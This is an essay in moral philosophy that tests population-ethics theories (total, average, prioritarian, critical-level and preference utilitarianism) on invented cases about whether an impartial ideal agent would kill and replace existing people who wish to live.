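# Whether an ideal agent that does not care how many people exist should honour people's wish to go on existing

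## The question and three test cases

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who comes to exist and how many people there are. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord 2017) gives the plainest example first: a person deciding whether to have a child. A related problem concerns people who already exist. Imagine an impartial, fully informed agent that attaches no value to the number of people. Some existing people strongly want to go on existing, but the world would contain more well-being without them. Should the agent keep them in existence, and would it do so if it made no mistakes?

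The agent's attitude has an everyday parallel in road safety, which Broome (2005) discusses in *Should We Value Population?*. When safer roads save people from an early death, many of them go on to have children, and the well-being of all their descendants is generally far larger than their own. Yet economists who put a value on road safety count the longer lives of the people saved and ignore the new lives that follow. This seems harmless for road safety, but the attitude is harder to defend when the survival of living people would prevent a larger total of well-being, because someone who does not care how many people exist cannot object that there would be fewer of them.

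### Keep, Replace and Remove

In a world of ten people, each person has had 40 units of well-being so far and strongly wants to go on existing. An agent has three options.

In Keep, the ten live on and gain 50 units each, so the future contains 500 units. In Replace, the ten painlessly cease to exist and ten new people get 60 units each, 600 in all. In Remove, four of the ten painlessly cease to exist and nobody replaces them. The other six use the resources the four would have used and gain 90 units each, 540 in all.

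Nobody in the example has children, and nobody outside it gains or loses. The six survivors' 90 units already account for any grief. In Replace and Remove, the agent causes the ending rather than merely failing to prevent it. These assumptions are artificial, but they leave only a few things to disagree about.

Replace has the same structure as Simon Knutsson's case of Suboptimal Earth, but on a smaller scale. In Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill everyone on Earth and put new sentient beings in their place, with a future sum of well-being that may be only slightly greater. *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* (richard_ngo, 2019) quotes the case.

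Remove has a different source. Many people say they are unenthusiastic about a larger population because resources are scarce and each newcomer leaves less for everyone else. Broome replies that the same is true, on average, of everyone already alive, since each further year of life uses up things others could have had. Yet hardly anyone would be glad to be rid of the living for that reason. Remove turns his reply into a choice. The four would have got 200 units from their resources, and the six get an extra 240 from them.

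### Well-being, wishes and the agent

Greaves's *Population axiology* treats a person's well-being level as a measure of how good or bad a state of affairs is for her. The three cases need a well-being scale with comparable differences and a zero. For a whole life, zero is usually the threshold at which the life becomes worth living. For a stretch of time, Broome's *Weighing Lives* sets zero at the level where going on would be neither better nor worse for the person, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The review also reports Broome's conclusion that lifetime well-being is the sum of a person's well-being at each time. This lets us add 40 and 50 to get a life worth 90.

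Not everyone accepts it. *Killing and Average Utility* (2010), a blog post on population ethics, suggests that well-being belongs to whole lives, so the harm of cutting a life short might easily outweigh a gain in momentary happiness. If an early end took 10 units off the value of each of the ten lives, beyond the 50 units each person misses, Replace would no longer come out ahead of Keep. The cases assume no such effect. A reader who believes in one can raise the newcomers' 60 units until Replace is ahead again, and the question will be the same.

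A preference is something a person wants, and the wish to go on existing is an existing person's preference not to cease to exist. It needs separate treatment from well-being here because someone who ceases to exist in Replace has had 40 units of well-being whether she longed to live or hardly minded. On theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, a thwarted wish would already have lowered the 40. The example leaves the wish out of the numbers so that its effect is visible when someone adds it.

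The idealised agent is an imagined decision-maker who is impartial, fully informed and free of errors of reasoning. Philosophers treat what such an agent would choose as some evidence of what ought to be done. The strength of that evidence depends on how the agent is described. Full information about everyone's lives does not by itself settle what the agent cares about, so two flawless reasoners who start from different values can disagree about Replace. Whether the agent would keep the existing people is therefore a separate question from whether it should.

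### Ceasing to exist and never existing

Broome defines "subtracting" a person as not bringing into existence someone who would otherwise have existed. He treats removing a person who already exists separately, as killing. This prevents an easy confusion between "there would be fewer people" and "some people would die".

The difference shows up in the counting. Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, distinguishes the population at a time from the timeless population, which consists of everyone who exists at some point in history, Julius Caesar included. Killing someone reduces the number of people alive afterwards. It does not take her out of the timeless population. (It may keep her future children out, which is why the example has none.)

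The total number of people who ever live is ten in both Keep and Remove, even though Remove leaves fewer people alive. In Replace the total is twenty, even though ten people are alive both before and after the replacement. An agent that claims not to care about population size therefore has to say whether it means this total or the number of people alive at a given time.

The existing people and the possible newcomers also differ in what they lose. On Broome's account, the harm of dying now is the gap between the goodness a life would have had and the goodness it has if it ends now. For each of the ten existing people, that gap is 90 minus 40, or 50 units. If the agent chooses Keep, the ten possible newcomers never exist, so none of them has less than she would otherwise have had, and none has a wish that goes unmet. It is agreed that an existing person can want to go on and that someone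 who never exists wants nothing, but how much should follow from this is disputed.

### What it means not to care about numbers

The total view is the simplest theory that might count as indifferent to population size. On this view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains a larger sum of well-being, whoever has it. Greaves writes the value of an outcome as the number of people in it multiplied by their average well-being. The number of people has no value of its own, so five people at 100 are exactly as good as ten at 50. In the test cases, the total view ranks Replace first with 600 units, Remove second with 540, and Keep last with 500. Counting past well-being does not change the order, because it adds the same 400 units to each total.

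In another sense, someone who holds the total view cares a good deal about numbers. If the average stays at 50 and the number of people doubles, the value doubles. Someone who wants a theory in which adding people does not make things better in this way may turn to averages.

Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, distinguishes six theories that could be called average utilitarianism and complains that critics treat them as one. Two of them matter here. The first averages well-being among the people alive at each moment and then sums those averages over time. The second adds up the well-being in each whole life and then averages over everyone who ever lives.

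Hurka illustrates the difference with a very happy world in which almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units a year and one man enjoys 900. The momentary average implies that someone should kill him, even though he is happy, because his presence lowers the average at every future moment. The whole-life average does not imply this, because his life would still count after his death but would contain fewer units, so the average would fall.

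If the future in the test cases is a single period that everyone then alive lives through, averaging that period's units over them gives 50 for Keep, 60 for Replace and 90 for Remove. Averaging over whole lives gives 90 for Keep, 50 for Replace and 94 for Remove. In Keep, ten people have 90 units each. In Replace, ten lives stop at 40 and ten new lives contain 60 each, for a total of 1,000 units over twenty lives. In Remove, four lives stop at 40 and six reach 130, for a total of 940 units over ten lives.

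| | Keep | Replace | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive afterwards | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| People who ever live | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Well-being still to come | 500 | 600 | 540 |
| Well-being over all of history | 900 | 1,000 | 940 |
| Average future well-being of those alive afterwards | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| Average lifetime well-being of everyone who ever lives | 90 | 50 | 94 |

So the whole-life average rejects Replace and accepts Remove. Like the total view, it prefers Remove to Keep because the six gain 240 units in total and the four lose 200. The two theories agree here because the same ten people ever live in both outcomes, and, as Greaves notes, summing and averaging rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is the same. Had the six gained only 30 units each from the extra resources, both theories would have favoured Keep.

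The rejection of Replace mostly isn't a matter of respect for the people already there, although it looks more like it. If the ten live on as in Keep and the ten newcomers arrive as well, with 60 units each and no harm to anyone, the whole-life average drops from 90 to 75. The newcomers therefore count against an outcome even when nobody has to make room for them. If they could have more than 140 units each, the whole-life average would favour Replace, even with every one of the ten still wanting to live. Hurka makes the related point that if everyone so far had lived extremely happily and future lives would be slightly less happy, the whole-life average would require people to stop having children and let humanity die out.

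*Sum of Averages* proposes another mixture, which sums the averages at particular times but still bases the value of a life on its lifetime well-being. Its results in the three cases would depend on how one assigns lives to times. But the wish itself does not enter the calculation under any choice of average, so every figure in the table would be the same if the ten were tired of life and would not mind ceasing to exist.

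Indifference to population size can also mean neutrality about adding people, the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. Greaves states this view for additions that leave everyone else's well-being unchanged. Jan Narveson's slogan for it is "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Most people who hold the view still think it bad to create miserable lives. Broome argues at length that "neither better nor worse" need not mean "exactly as good".

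Neutrality is incompatible with the total view, on which an extra person with 60 units makes the world 60 units better, and with the whole-life average view, on which adding that person is neutral only if the existing average is 60. Two philosophers can both say that they don't care how many people there are, yet disagree about whether a single happy child improves the world. Neutrality concerns adding people, and subtracting them in Broome's sense, but by itself it implies nothing about ending the life of someone who exists.

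People often support neutrality with the person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. This view tends to favour Keep over Replace, since the newcomers are no worse off if they never exist.

### Three ways to honour a wish

An agent that gives some weight to the wish to go on existing could count each thwarted wish as a loss of *w* units, on top of the well-being the person misses, and weigh that loss against everything else. Subtracting these losses from the future totals leaves Keep at 500, Replace at 600 − 10*w* and Remove at 540 − 4*w*. At *w* = 10, all three equal 500. Keep is best if *w* is higher, and Replace is best if it is lower. Remove is never the single best option. An agent that weighs wishes this way may sincerely honour them and still end ten lives if the newcomers are happy enough.

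It could instead give the wish lexical priority, which means that no amount of extra well-being can outweigh it. The agent would then choose Keep over Replace whether the newcomers would have 60 units or 60 million. But it would still weigh wishes against each other. If keeping all ten now meant that five of them would die next year against their will, it would choose Remove, which thwarts only four wishes.

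The agent could instead treat the wish as a constraint, a limit on what it may do to people whatever the results. Greaves mentions such side-constraints, which she credits to Robert Nozick, as one way a moral theory can limit the pursuit of the good. A constraint need not change how the agent ranks outcomes, so the agent may judge that Replace is the better world and still refuse to bring it about.

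Hurka took this line in a later article, *Value and Population Size* (1983), in answer to the worry that some population principles would recommend killing people of below-average happiness. He argued that such principles need to be combined with constraints, above all against killing existing people. *Killing and Average Utility* objects that these people's deaths would be bad even if nature caused them. If only the killing were wrong, one would have to hope for lightning to strike the less happy, which no decent person does.

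That seems right, and it counts against relying only on a constraint against killing. It does not show that the constraint is mistaken, because an agent could count the deaths as bad and also refuse to cause them. The difference affects what the idealised agent would do. If lightning were about to strike the ten and clear the way for the newcomers, an agent that gave enough weight to people's wish to go on existing would have a reason to save them. An agent that recognised only a constraint against killing would have no such reason, and if it accepted the total view, it would have a reason to let them die.

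### Where the disagreement lies

Philosophers disagree about how much weight the wish carries. *The Time Relative Account of Interests* takes a middle position, holding that a reason to make things better for a particular individual is sometimes stronger than an impersonal reason to produce the same amount of well-being. Philosophers also disagree about whether indifference to adding people is coherent. Broome argues that neutrality cannot survive as a view about goodness, and *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) replies that it can if correctly interpreted. It is also unclear how idealisation affects the wish. A person who badly wants to go on existing might want something else if she knew more and reasoned better, and the agent would then have to decide which wish to honour.

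## The view that only the sum of well-being counts

The total view ranks Replace first. If a painless death is bad only because it prevents the good life that would have followed, then equal well-being in somebody else's life makes up for the loss. Each of the ten would lose 50 units of well-being, and each newcomer would have 60. Anyone who rejects Replace has to identify something else that is bad about the deaths, or deny that the newcomers' 600 units are a gain.

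The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, quoted by McMahan (2025) in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, argues that people seem to do something bad if they knowingly create a miserable being, and that it is then difficult to explain why they would not do something good by creating a happy one.

Some defences of eating meat use the same reasoning. The National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011), an extract from Singer's book *Practical Ethics*, describes the argument that meat eaters cause one animal's death but bring the next into existence, and that the next animal's pleasant life makes up for the loss of the first animal's. Singer calls this the replaceability argument. A being is replaceable if creating another at least as well off makes up for the loss caused by killing it painlessly. The total view gives no reason to limit this argument to animals.

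### What hedonism adds

People who hold the total view can disagree about what well-being is. Hedonists think it consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain, so a wish matters only through what somebody feels. The wish to go on existing can make a person anxious when death is near. But if she dies in her sleep without warning, she never feels the frustration of her wish, so for hedonists the loss *w* for each wish thwarted in this way is zero.

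The first three editions of Singer's *Practical Ethics* defend preference utilitarianism, which gives the wish to live a weight of its own. He and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later defended hedonism in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, quotes their statement that for a hedonist the distinction between beings with and without self-awareness "is not intrinsically significant". In their view, killing humans is generally worse than killing animals because it causes more unhappiness among those close to the victim and more anxiety among people who fear being next.

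The book's discussion of replaceability is about three pages long, and McMahan calls it "brief and inconclusive". Zuolo thinks hedonism endorses replaceability even more clearly than Singer's earlier theory did. McMahan replies that the change of theory makes no difference. He argues that counting well-being impersonally, wherever it occurs, is what makes people replaceable. A hedonist could instead count only effects on individuals who exist whatever the agent does, and would then reject Replace. McMahan rejects that version too, because it implies there is no reason, apart from effects on others, not to create someone whose life would be wholly bad.

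He is right that hedonism doesn't lead to Replace by itself. But it gives no weight to people's wish to go on existing, which a less hedonistic believer in the total view might have counted.

### Longer lives or more lives

Because Replace involves killing, it is hard to tell how much of the resistance to it is resistance to adding up well-being. In *Life Extension versus Replacement*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (2008) compares two outcomes that involve no killing. In one, five billion people live for 100 years, and then another five billion live for 100 years. In the other, the first five billion live for 200 years and nobody follows them. Everyone has the same well-being per year, so hedonists who hold the total view must call the outcomes equally good. Arrhenius reports a widespread opinion that the outcome with longer lives is better, perhaps even if it contains somewhat less total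 well-being.

Critical-level utilitarianism, which Broome defends, captures some of that opinion while staying close to the total view. It subtracts a fixed amount *k* from each life's well-being before adding the lives up. In the test cases, Keep is worth 900 − 10*k*, Replace 1,000 − 20*k* and Remove 940 − 10*k*. Keep beats Replace if *k* is above 10, but Remove still beats Keep by 40 units whatever *k* is, since both contain ten lives.

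Arrhenius thinks *k* would have to be very high to match what people believe. Suppose a couple can give their child 80 very good years, or let her die at 41 and have a second child who gets the 80 years. Even if *k* equals the value of 40 very good years, the second option is better under the theory. But the higher this critical level is, the more good lives fall below it and count as negative, and enough of them make an outcome worse than one full of terrible suffering. He rejects the theory for this reason.

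Gregory Lewis, by contrast, argues in *How much life does a man need?* that life extension is immoral. The universe can support only a finite amount of life, so people who live much longer leave less for others, some of whom will never exist. Lewis thinks the same years do more good as new lives than as additions to lives already worth living.

His argument does not simply add up well-being. It uses a prioritarian principle, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who have had less:

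V = G(f₁) + G(f₂) + … + G(f_N)

Each f is one person's lifetime well-being, N is the number of people who ever live, and G is a function that rises ever more slowly. If G were a straight line, this would be the total view. Because G flattens, ten units of well-being add more value when they go to a new person, who starts from zero, than when they go to someone whose life already contains some well-being.

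Lewis leaves the exact curve open, but taking the square root of each person's well-being shows how such a curve works in the test cases. Keep is worth 10√90, or about 95. Remove is worth slightly less, about 94, because it takes well-being from four people and gives it to six who end up with far more. Replace is worth about 141. Newcomers would need just over 10 units each, rather than 60, to put Replace ahead of Keep, even though the existing people would lose 50 each and the total would fall by almost 400. Priority for the worse off makes existing people easier to replace here, because they have already had some life, though it might seem to protect them.

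Lewis also offers a thought experiment called the existence lottery. Either a technology extends one person's life from 70 years to 700, or ten people live for 70 years each, one after another. Ten people must choose between these options without knowing which of the ten they will be. Lewis expects them to prefer a guaranteed 70 years to a one-in-ten chance of 700. The expected number of years is the same either way, so their preference comes only from their dislike of risk.

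The lottery argument also depends on counting never existing as a way of losing. Lewis defends this by comparing someone who never exists to someone who has never opened an account at a bank and so has zero holdings there. But the person without an account exists, unlike the possible newcomer. His prioritarian argument is safer because it doesn't need this claim.

### Do later years add less?

Both arguments may have an implausible implication. If two lives of 40 years are better than one of 80, four lives of 20 should be better still, and so on down to enormous numbers of lives that last an instant. Lewis calls this "Logan's sprint". He replies that childhood is partly an investment in the much greater goods of adult life, so very short lives waste that investment. He also thinks that after some age, each further year adds less than the one before.

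The best lifespan would then lie somewhere in between. Lewis guesses that it is shorter than 70 years, because he would rather have 60 years for certain than a three-quarters chance of 80. He suggests spending some of the health budget on promoting smoking, alcohol and fatty food. In a footnote he mentions compulsory suicide or killing at a fixed age as an option for strict consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results.

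Suppose there is a fixed number of years of life to share out. Total well-being is then greatest when the average year is as good as possible. On the total view, starting a new life is therefore better than extending an existing one only if the existing person's next year would be worse than the average year of a whole new life, childhood included, so a slight decline after life's peak is not enough. If adult years stay equally good and childhood is worse, extending a life always gives the larger total.

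Singer's older thought experiment about an anti-ageing pill depends on the same average. According to Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells*, the pill prolongs middle age, and population controls halve the number of people born. Russell Blackford, a critic of Singer's conclusion, assigns the long-lived an average of 4.5 units of happiness a year. One billion of them living for 150 years would have 675 billion units in total. Two billion people living for 75 years would live the same total number of years, so their total happiness would be higher if they averaged more than 4.5 units a year.

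Lewis gives several reasons to expect later years to add less. People do what is most valuable to them first, and an immortal might get bored, although he is confident he could keep himself interested for a couple of millennia. He also notes that people usually prefer a certain ten more years to an even chance of twenty. This last reason is weak, since the preference might reflect caution or impatience rather than a belief that the second decade would be worse. Lewis acknowledges such influences but thinks the intuition remains even after allowing for them.

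Commenters in a forum discussion also called *Life Extension versus Replacement* show little agreement on whether to give an existing person 100 more years or create someone who will live for 100. One, about to turn 24, reports that life gets better every year. Another thinks later years might bring weakness and cynicism, or mastery and very old friendships. A third points out that a society that keeps replacing people has to keep paying to raise new ones.

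MacLean observes in *Longevity* that one beach holiday more or less makes no difference to the value of a normal life, which seems to favour diminishing returns. But he also argues that the value of a life cannot be reduced to the satisfaction of desires or interests. If he is right, adding up what each year contains may be the wrong way to value any life, including a newcomer's.

Lewis admits that flat or increasing returns would be a "show-stopper" for anyone not persuaded by the lottery cases. He may be conceding too much, given his own principle. Suppose the first 20 years of life add nothing and every later year adds the same amount. On the total view, the best life is as long as possible. With the square-root curve, the best length is 40 years, even though the later years never get worse. Priority for the worse off can therefore support replacement without diminishing returns, which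 the plain sum cannot do.

These doubts affect how often cases like Replace would arise, but not the verdict on Replace itself, where the newcomers get more well-being than the existing people would have had.

### Killing everyone for slightly more well-being

Suboptimal Earth, the case behind Replace, does not specify how well off the existing people are. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) adds Suboptimal Paradise, a case in which the world contains no suffering and someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. Traditional utilitarianism, as Knutsson defines it, applies the total view to acts by counting an act as right if and only if no available alternative would produce a larger sum of well-being. It therefore implies that the killing is right in both cases.

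Under negative utilitarianism, the only aim is to minimise suffering, or negative well-being. Critics have objected since the 1950s that this would make it right to kill everyone painlessly, because the dead don't suffer. Many of these critics prefer traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson argues that they cannot use this objection to support their preference, since traditional utilitarianism faces objections that are at least as persuasive.

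If a new population would have more suffering than the present one but also a larger surplus of happiness over suffering, killing and replacing everyone would be wrong under negative utilitarianism but obligatory under traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson finds this worse than killing to prevent suffering, which he compares to putting down an injured animal or shooting someone who is about to commit murder. His judgement rests partly on his doubts that positive well-being exists at all, so he sees little benefit to weigh against the killing. But a reader who thinks happiness is real can still accept that each theory implies killing everyone would be right in some circumstances.

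A utilitarian can accept the conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian quoted by Knutsson, comes close to accepting it. He writes that people should "step down" in favour of happier successors, whom he expects to be first genetically improved beings and later artificial intelligences. Knutsson knows of no case where Tännsjö has defended killing people to make room for these successors, and notes that he may be thinking of a gradual and peaceful change. People who step down also do so willingly, whereas the ten people in Replace want to stay.

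Someone who goes further than Tännsjö can say that our horror at killing guides us well in ordinary life, where killing nearly always makes things worse overall, but not in an imaginary case where it makes things better. This position is consistent, but it requires dismissing one of people's firmest moral judgements in favour of a theory that seems plausible partly because it fits their other judgements.

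Most of the other replies concern what would happen in practice. A plan to replace everyone might fail, and even preparing for it would spread fear. Knutsson adds that utilitarians have strong tactical reasons to compromise with people who want other things, since nobody cooperates willingly with someone who might kill them. If any one of several people might someday gain the power to replace the rest, all of them can also benefit from promising in advance not to use it.

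R. M. Hare argued that people should not usually decide what to do by calculating total well-being, because they do more good by developing firm habits and following ordinary moral rules, including a rule against killing. Knutsson replies that this changes how people should deliberate but not which acts are right. If killing everyone would produce the best results, it would still be right, and it might be best for at least one powerful person to be prepared to do it.

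### Why side effects drop out

The practical replies rely on facts that the test cases exclude. The figures already include grief, and any earlier fear is part of the 40 units each person has had, which are the same in every option. The idealised agent knows that the newcomers will arrive and get their 60 units, so there is no risk of failure. It also does not need Hare's firm habits, which help people who would otherwise miscalculate or favour themselves.

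Secret killings raise the problem even without an ideal agent. A murder that nobody discovers does not make others afraid, and Zuolo argues that neither Singer's earlier theory nor his later one can rule such killings out. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend "esoteric morality", the idea that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Zuolo objects that Singer has not shown that such exceptions to the rule against killing would be rare. The ideal agent would be better than any human at spotting them.

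Cooperation is harder to exclude, because it depends on who else exists. The agent needs nothing from the ten and has promised them nothing, and on the total view a promise would matter only through the results of keeping it. But Knutsson describes an argument that could apply in a very large universe. On some theories of rational choice, an agent should treat its own decision as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do. If it overrides the wishes of the people in its power, it should expect more agents elsewhere to act in ways it disapproves of. That could give even a perfect reasoner who holds the total view a reason to choose Keep. The argument gives no such reason in a world containing only the ten and the agent, and in a very large universe the agent would be sparing the ten for the sake of results far away.

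One commenter on *Life Extension versus Replacement* tried to imagine a world where replacing people has no side effects. People appear as full-grown adults and later dissolve painlessly, not knowing that this will happen, and everyone else's memories of them vanish at once. The commenter still preferred extending a life to creating a new one, but with much less confidence. Another replied that such a world would make death worse, because people would lose their ties to others as well as their lives and could not plan for the time they had. These are only two people's reactions, but they suggest that grief and fear explain only part of the resistance to replacement. A hedonist who holds the total view has to treat the rest as a mistake.

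## The view that thwarting a wish to live cannot be offset by new people

Preference utilitarians judge acts by how far they satisfy or frustrate what individuals want. For them, a person's wish to go on existing counts even if she never feels its frustration, so resisting replacement need not be a mistake. Singer held this view before he turned to hedonism, and he thought one of its main advantages was that it could explain why people are not replaceable.

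### Singer's argument

Singer took the theory from R. M. Hare, his mentor at Oxford. In the formulation that McMahan quotes, an act that goes against anyone's preference is wrong unless contrary preferences outweigh that one. Killing a person who prefers to go on living is therefore wrong, other things being equal. The possible newcomers in Replace have no wishes that Keep would thwart.

The argument covers only beings that can think of themselves as existing over time. For a self-aware being, Singer writes in the extract from *Practical Ethics* published by the National Humanities Center, "death inflicts a loss for which the birth of another is insufficient compensation". He contrasts such beings with animals that are conscious but have no idea of their own future. Such an animal expects nothing when it falls asleep, and when it wakes it is not aware that it existed before. Singer argues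 that, from the animal's point of view, being killed in its sleep and replaced would be no different from losing and regaining consciousness.

Singer supports this by asking what an impartial person would find if she imagined herself in each position. She would find that a self-aware being has desires about the time after its next sleep, such as to finish its studies, have children or go on living, and that a merely conscious animal has none. Killing a person therefore thwarts her plans as well as her wish to live, and *w*, the value of a wish in the test cases, can stand for the combined value of all these desires.

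Lori Gruen, a philosopher who commented on the extract, doubts the line is so clear. If someone painlessly kills a cow on her way to greener grass, the cow never gets there, so any desire that takes time to satisfy gives its holder an interest in staying alive. Singer agrees that the capacity to anticipate the future comes in degrees, and that the wrongness of killing should vary with it. This extends some protection to more animals without weakening the protection of the ten, who plainly want to live.

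If only preferences counted, there would be no direct objection to painlessly killing a newborn baby, who cannot yet want a future. Partly for this reason, Singer also recognised preference-independent value, the value that pleasure or happiness has whether or not anyone wants it. Killing a happy baby prevents some of this value, but creating another happy baby can make up for the loss. Singer hoped that creating someone new could not make up for thwarting a person's wish to live.

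### Hart's objection and the reply from thirst

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reviewed the first edition of *Practical Ethics* and argued that preference utilitarianism makes people just as replaceable as hedonism does. Under both theories, an agent should produce as much pleasure or preference satisfaction as possible. If the preferences of other people may outweigh someone's desire to live, Hart asked, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?"

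Mark Bernstein, another commentator on the extract, imagines being replaced by a near-clone who can exist only after Bernstein dies and who would satisfy more of his own preferences than Bernstein would have done. Bernstein sees no impartial reason for a preference utilitarian who counts everyone's satisfactions to object to the replacement.

Singer answers that satisfying an existing preference is different from creating one in order to satisfy it. Anyone with an unsatisfied preference wants it satisfied, since that is what having a preference means. Whether she should welcome a new preference depends on what else she wants. People walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite because they already want the pleasure the appetite will bring, but they don't make themselves thirsty merely because they know there will be plenty of water. Singer concludes that creating and satisfying a new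 desire is in itself neither good nor bad if it serves none of the person's longer-standing desires.

He compares an unsatisfied preference to a debt in a moral ledger. Satisfying the preference cancels the debt but adds no credit. On this debit view of preferences, killing someone who wants to live leaves a debt that nobody can cancel. Creating a new person and satisfying her preferences opens a new debt and then cancels it, but the old one remains.

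### Counting the wishes

A case in which only wishes to go on existing count, and not well-being, shows how much difference the debit view makes. There are ten existing people and *n* possible newcomers, and the agent satisfies the wish of every newcomer it creates.

Suppose a satisfied wish adds *w* and a thwarted wish adds nothing. Keep is worth 10*w* and Replace is worth *nw*, so the two options tie with ten newcomers and Replace is better with eleven or more. This is the result Hart had in mind, since satisfying a new wish does as much good as satisfying an old one.

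If a thwarted wish also subtracts *w*, Keep is still worth 10*w*, but Replace falls to *nw* − 10*w*. Replace is then better only if there are more than twenty newcomers, because each death removes a satisfied wish and adds a thwarted one. Counting a thwarted wish more heavily raises this threshold but does not remove it. If a thwarted wish subtracts 5*w*, for example, Replace is better only with more than sixty newcomers.

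On the debit view, a satisfied wish adds nothing and a thwarted wish subtracts *w*. So Keep is worth zero and Replace is worth −10*w*, however many new people there are.

| Value of each wish | Keep | Replace | Remove | Replace beats Keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied +*w*, thwarted 0 | 10*w* | *nw* | 6*w* | if *n* is above 10 |
| Satisfied +*w*, thwarted −*w* | 10*w* | *nw* − 10*w* | 2*w* | if *n* is above 20 |
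| Satisfied 0, thwarted −*w* | 0 | −10*w* | −4*w* | never |

The debit view protects the ten because the newcomers' satisfied wishes earn no credit under it. A thwarted wish need not count as any worse than it does in other preference theories. Singer's answer to Hart therefore depends on whether it is right to withhold that credit.

### Fehige's antifrustrationism

The debit view rests on the general principle that adding a satisfied preference makes the world no better. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, calls this antifrustrationism. He assumes that a world's value depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated, and argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and having no preference are equally good. In his words, "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied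 preferrers."

He argues from an example in which someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has a satisfied preference that she would otherwise have lacked, yet the paint and the pill don't seem to have done her any good. The example is cleaner than Singer's because wanting a tree to be red need not be unpleasant, whereas thirst is, which might explain why nobody wants to become thirsty.

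The example of Kate may still not establish the general principle. Bernstein suspects that satisfying a desire is good only if the desire is worth satisfying. If so, Kate gains nothing because the colour of the tree doesn't matter, and the example leaves open whether she would gain from coming to love music and then hearing it. Anyone who generalises from Kate has to explain why her desire is like those that people build their lives around.

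The forum post *conditional interests asymmetries and ea priorities* defends a similar principle, that interests give us reasons to satisfy them but not to create them. Promises seem to work the same way. If someone knows she would break a promise, she has a reason not to make it, but knowing she would keep it gives her no reason to make it. The comparison explains how frustration could count against creating a preference without satisfaction counting in favour. It also assumes that desires resemble obligations, which is more plausible for thirst than for an interest in astronomy.

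Fehige starts from the belief that morality is essentially all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences. He and Wessels say they share this belief in the preface to their collection, *Preferences* (1998), and acknowledge that some people consider it unsound and old-fashioned. Someone who accepts it cannot appeal to happiness as a separate good to avoid antifrustrationism's unwelcome conclusions about having children.

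### The charge that every new life is a loss

At first the debit view seems to get two common judgements right. Most people think it wrong to create a child who will be miserable for a year or two and then die, but they don't think anyone is obliged to create a happy child. On the debit view, the miserable child would have many preferences that nobody could satisfy, while creating and satisfying the happy child's preferences would make no net difference.

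The debit view also explains a judgement about people who do not yet exist. In a case Singer takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a woman knows that any child she conceives within three months will have a significant disability but a life worth living. If she waits, she will have a different child without the disability. Most people think she should wait, even though the child she would have by not waiting could not have existed without the disability. On the debit view, not waiting is wrong because that child would probably have more unsatisfied preferences than the other.

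However, everyone has some unsatisfied preferences. Suppose a new person has a thousand equally strong desires in her life and satisfies 999 of them. On this view, the 999 add no value and the frustrated one counts against her existence, so the world would be better without her. If a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, and a frustrated preference is worse than a satisfied one, then a frustrated preference is also worse than no preference. Singer admits that the debit view, taken alone, implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born. The view that it is wrong to create people is called antinatalism.

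Singer tests the conclusion by comparing two universes. The Nonsentient Universe never contains any conscious life. In the Peopled Universe, several billion people have love, friendship, meaningful work and great art, and they prevent many kinds of suffering, but they are mortal and cannot satisfy all their desires. Singer finds it obvious that the Peopled Universe is better, though he doubts that any argument would persuade someone who denied it. He allows that a preference utilitarian could call the two equally good and attribute our reluctance to agree to an evolved instinct to reproduce. But the ledger implies that the Nonsentient Universe is better, because only the Peopled Universe contains debts.

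The same calculation can favour killing the ten people it was meant to protect. If they live on, they will form new desires and fail to satisfy some of them. Let *d* be the total disvalue of each person's future frustrations. Keep is then worth −10*d*, while killing all ten without replacing them is worth −10*w*. If *d* is larger than *w*, the debit view favours killing them, even if they want to live and would satisfy most of their desires. A short future might contain too little frustration for *d* to exceed *w*, but in a very long one frustrations could keep accumulating, whereas killing thwarts the wish to live only once.

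A defender could reply that anyone who foresees these disappointments and still wants to live must have a wish strong enough to outweigh them. That is a sensible description of how people choose, but it is awkward for the debit view. People put up with future disappointments partly because they expect future satisfactions, and on the debit view those satisfactions have no positive value.

Singer avoids the conclusion that a lifeless universe would be better by accepting preference-independent value. The Peopled Universe can then be better because it contains pleasure, and perhaps love, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty, all of which may be good independently of anyone's preferences. Jan Narveson, commenting on the extract, rejects this solution because he thinks there is no such value, and that someone who prefers an empty universe merely has strange preferences. Singer himself points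 out a different problem, which is that his view requires trade-offs between two kinds of value, while a utilitarian with only one kind faces no such trade-offs. He finds it hard to say what an agent should do when the two clash.

### McMahan's objections

McMahan begins by classifying thirst as a conditional desire, using a distinction drawn by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A conditional desire matters only if the person who has it will be alive anyway, while a categorical desire gives her a reason to stay alive. Someone who expects to be alive tomorrow wants water tomorrow, but she doesn't normally stay alive in order to drink it. She might well stay alive to see her children grow up or to finish a book.

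McMahan accepts that the debit view fits some conditional desires, though he notes that a drink of water can be intensely pleasurable to someone who is dehydrated enough. But he thinks categorical desires are different, because satisfying them adds to a person's well-being rather than only removing a lack. This distinction weakens Singer's use of the thirst example, since the wish at issue in Keep and Replace is a wish to live.

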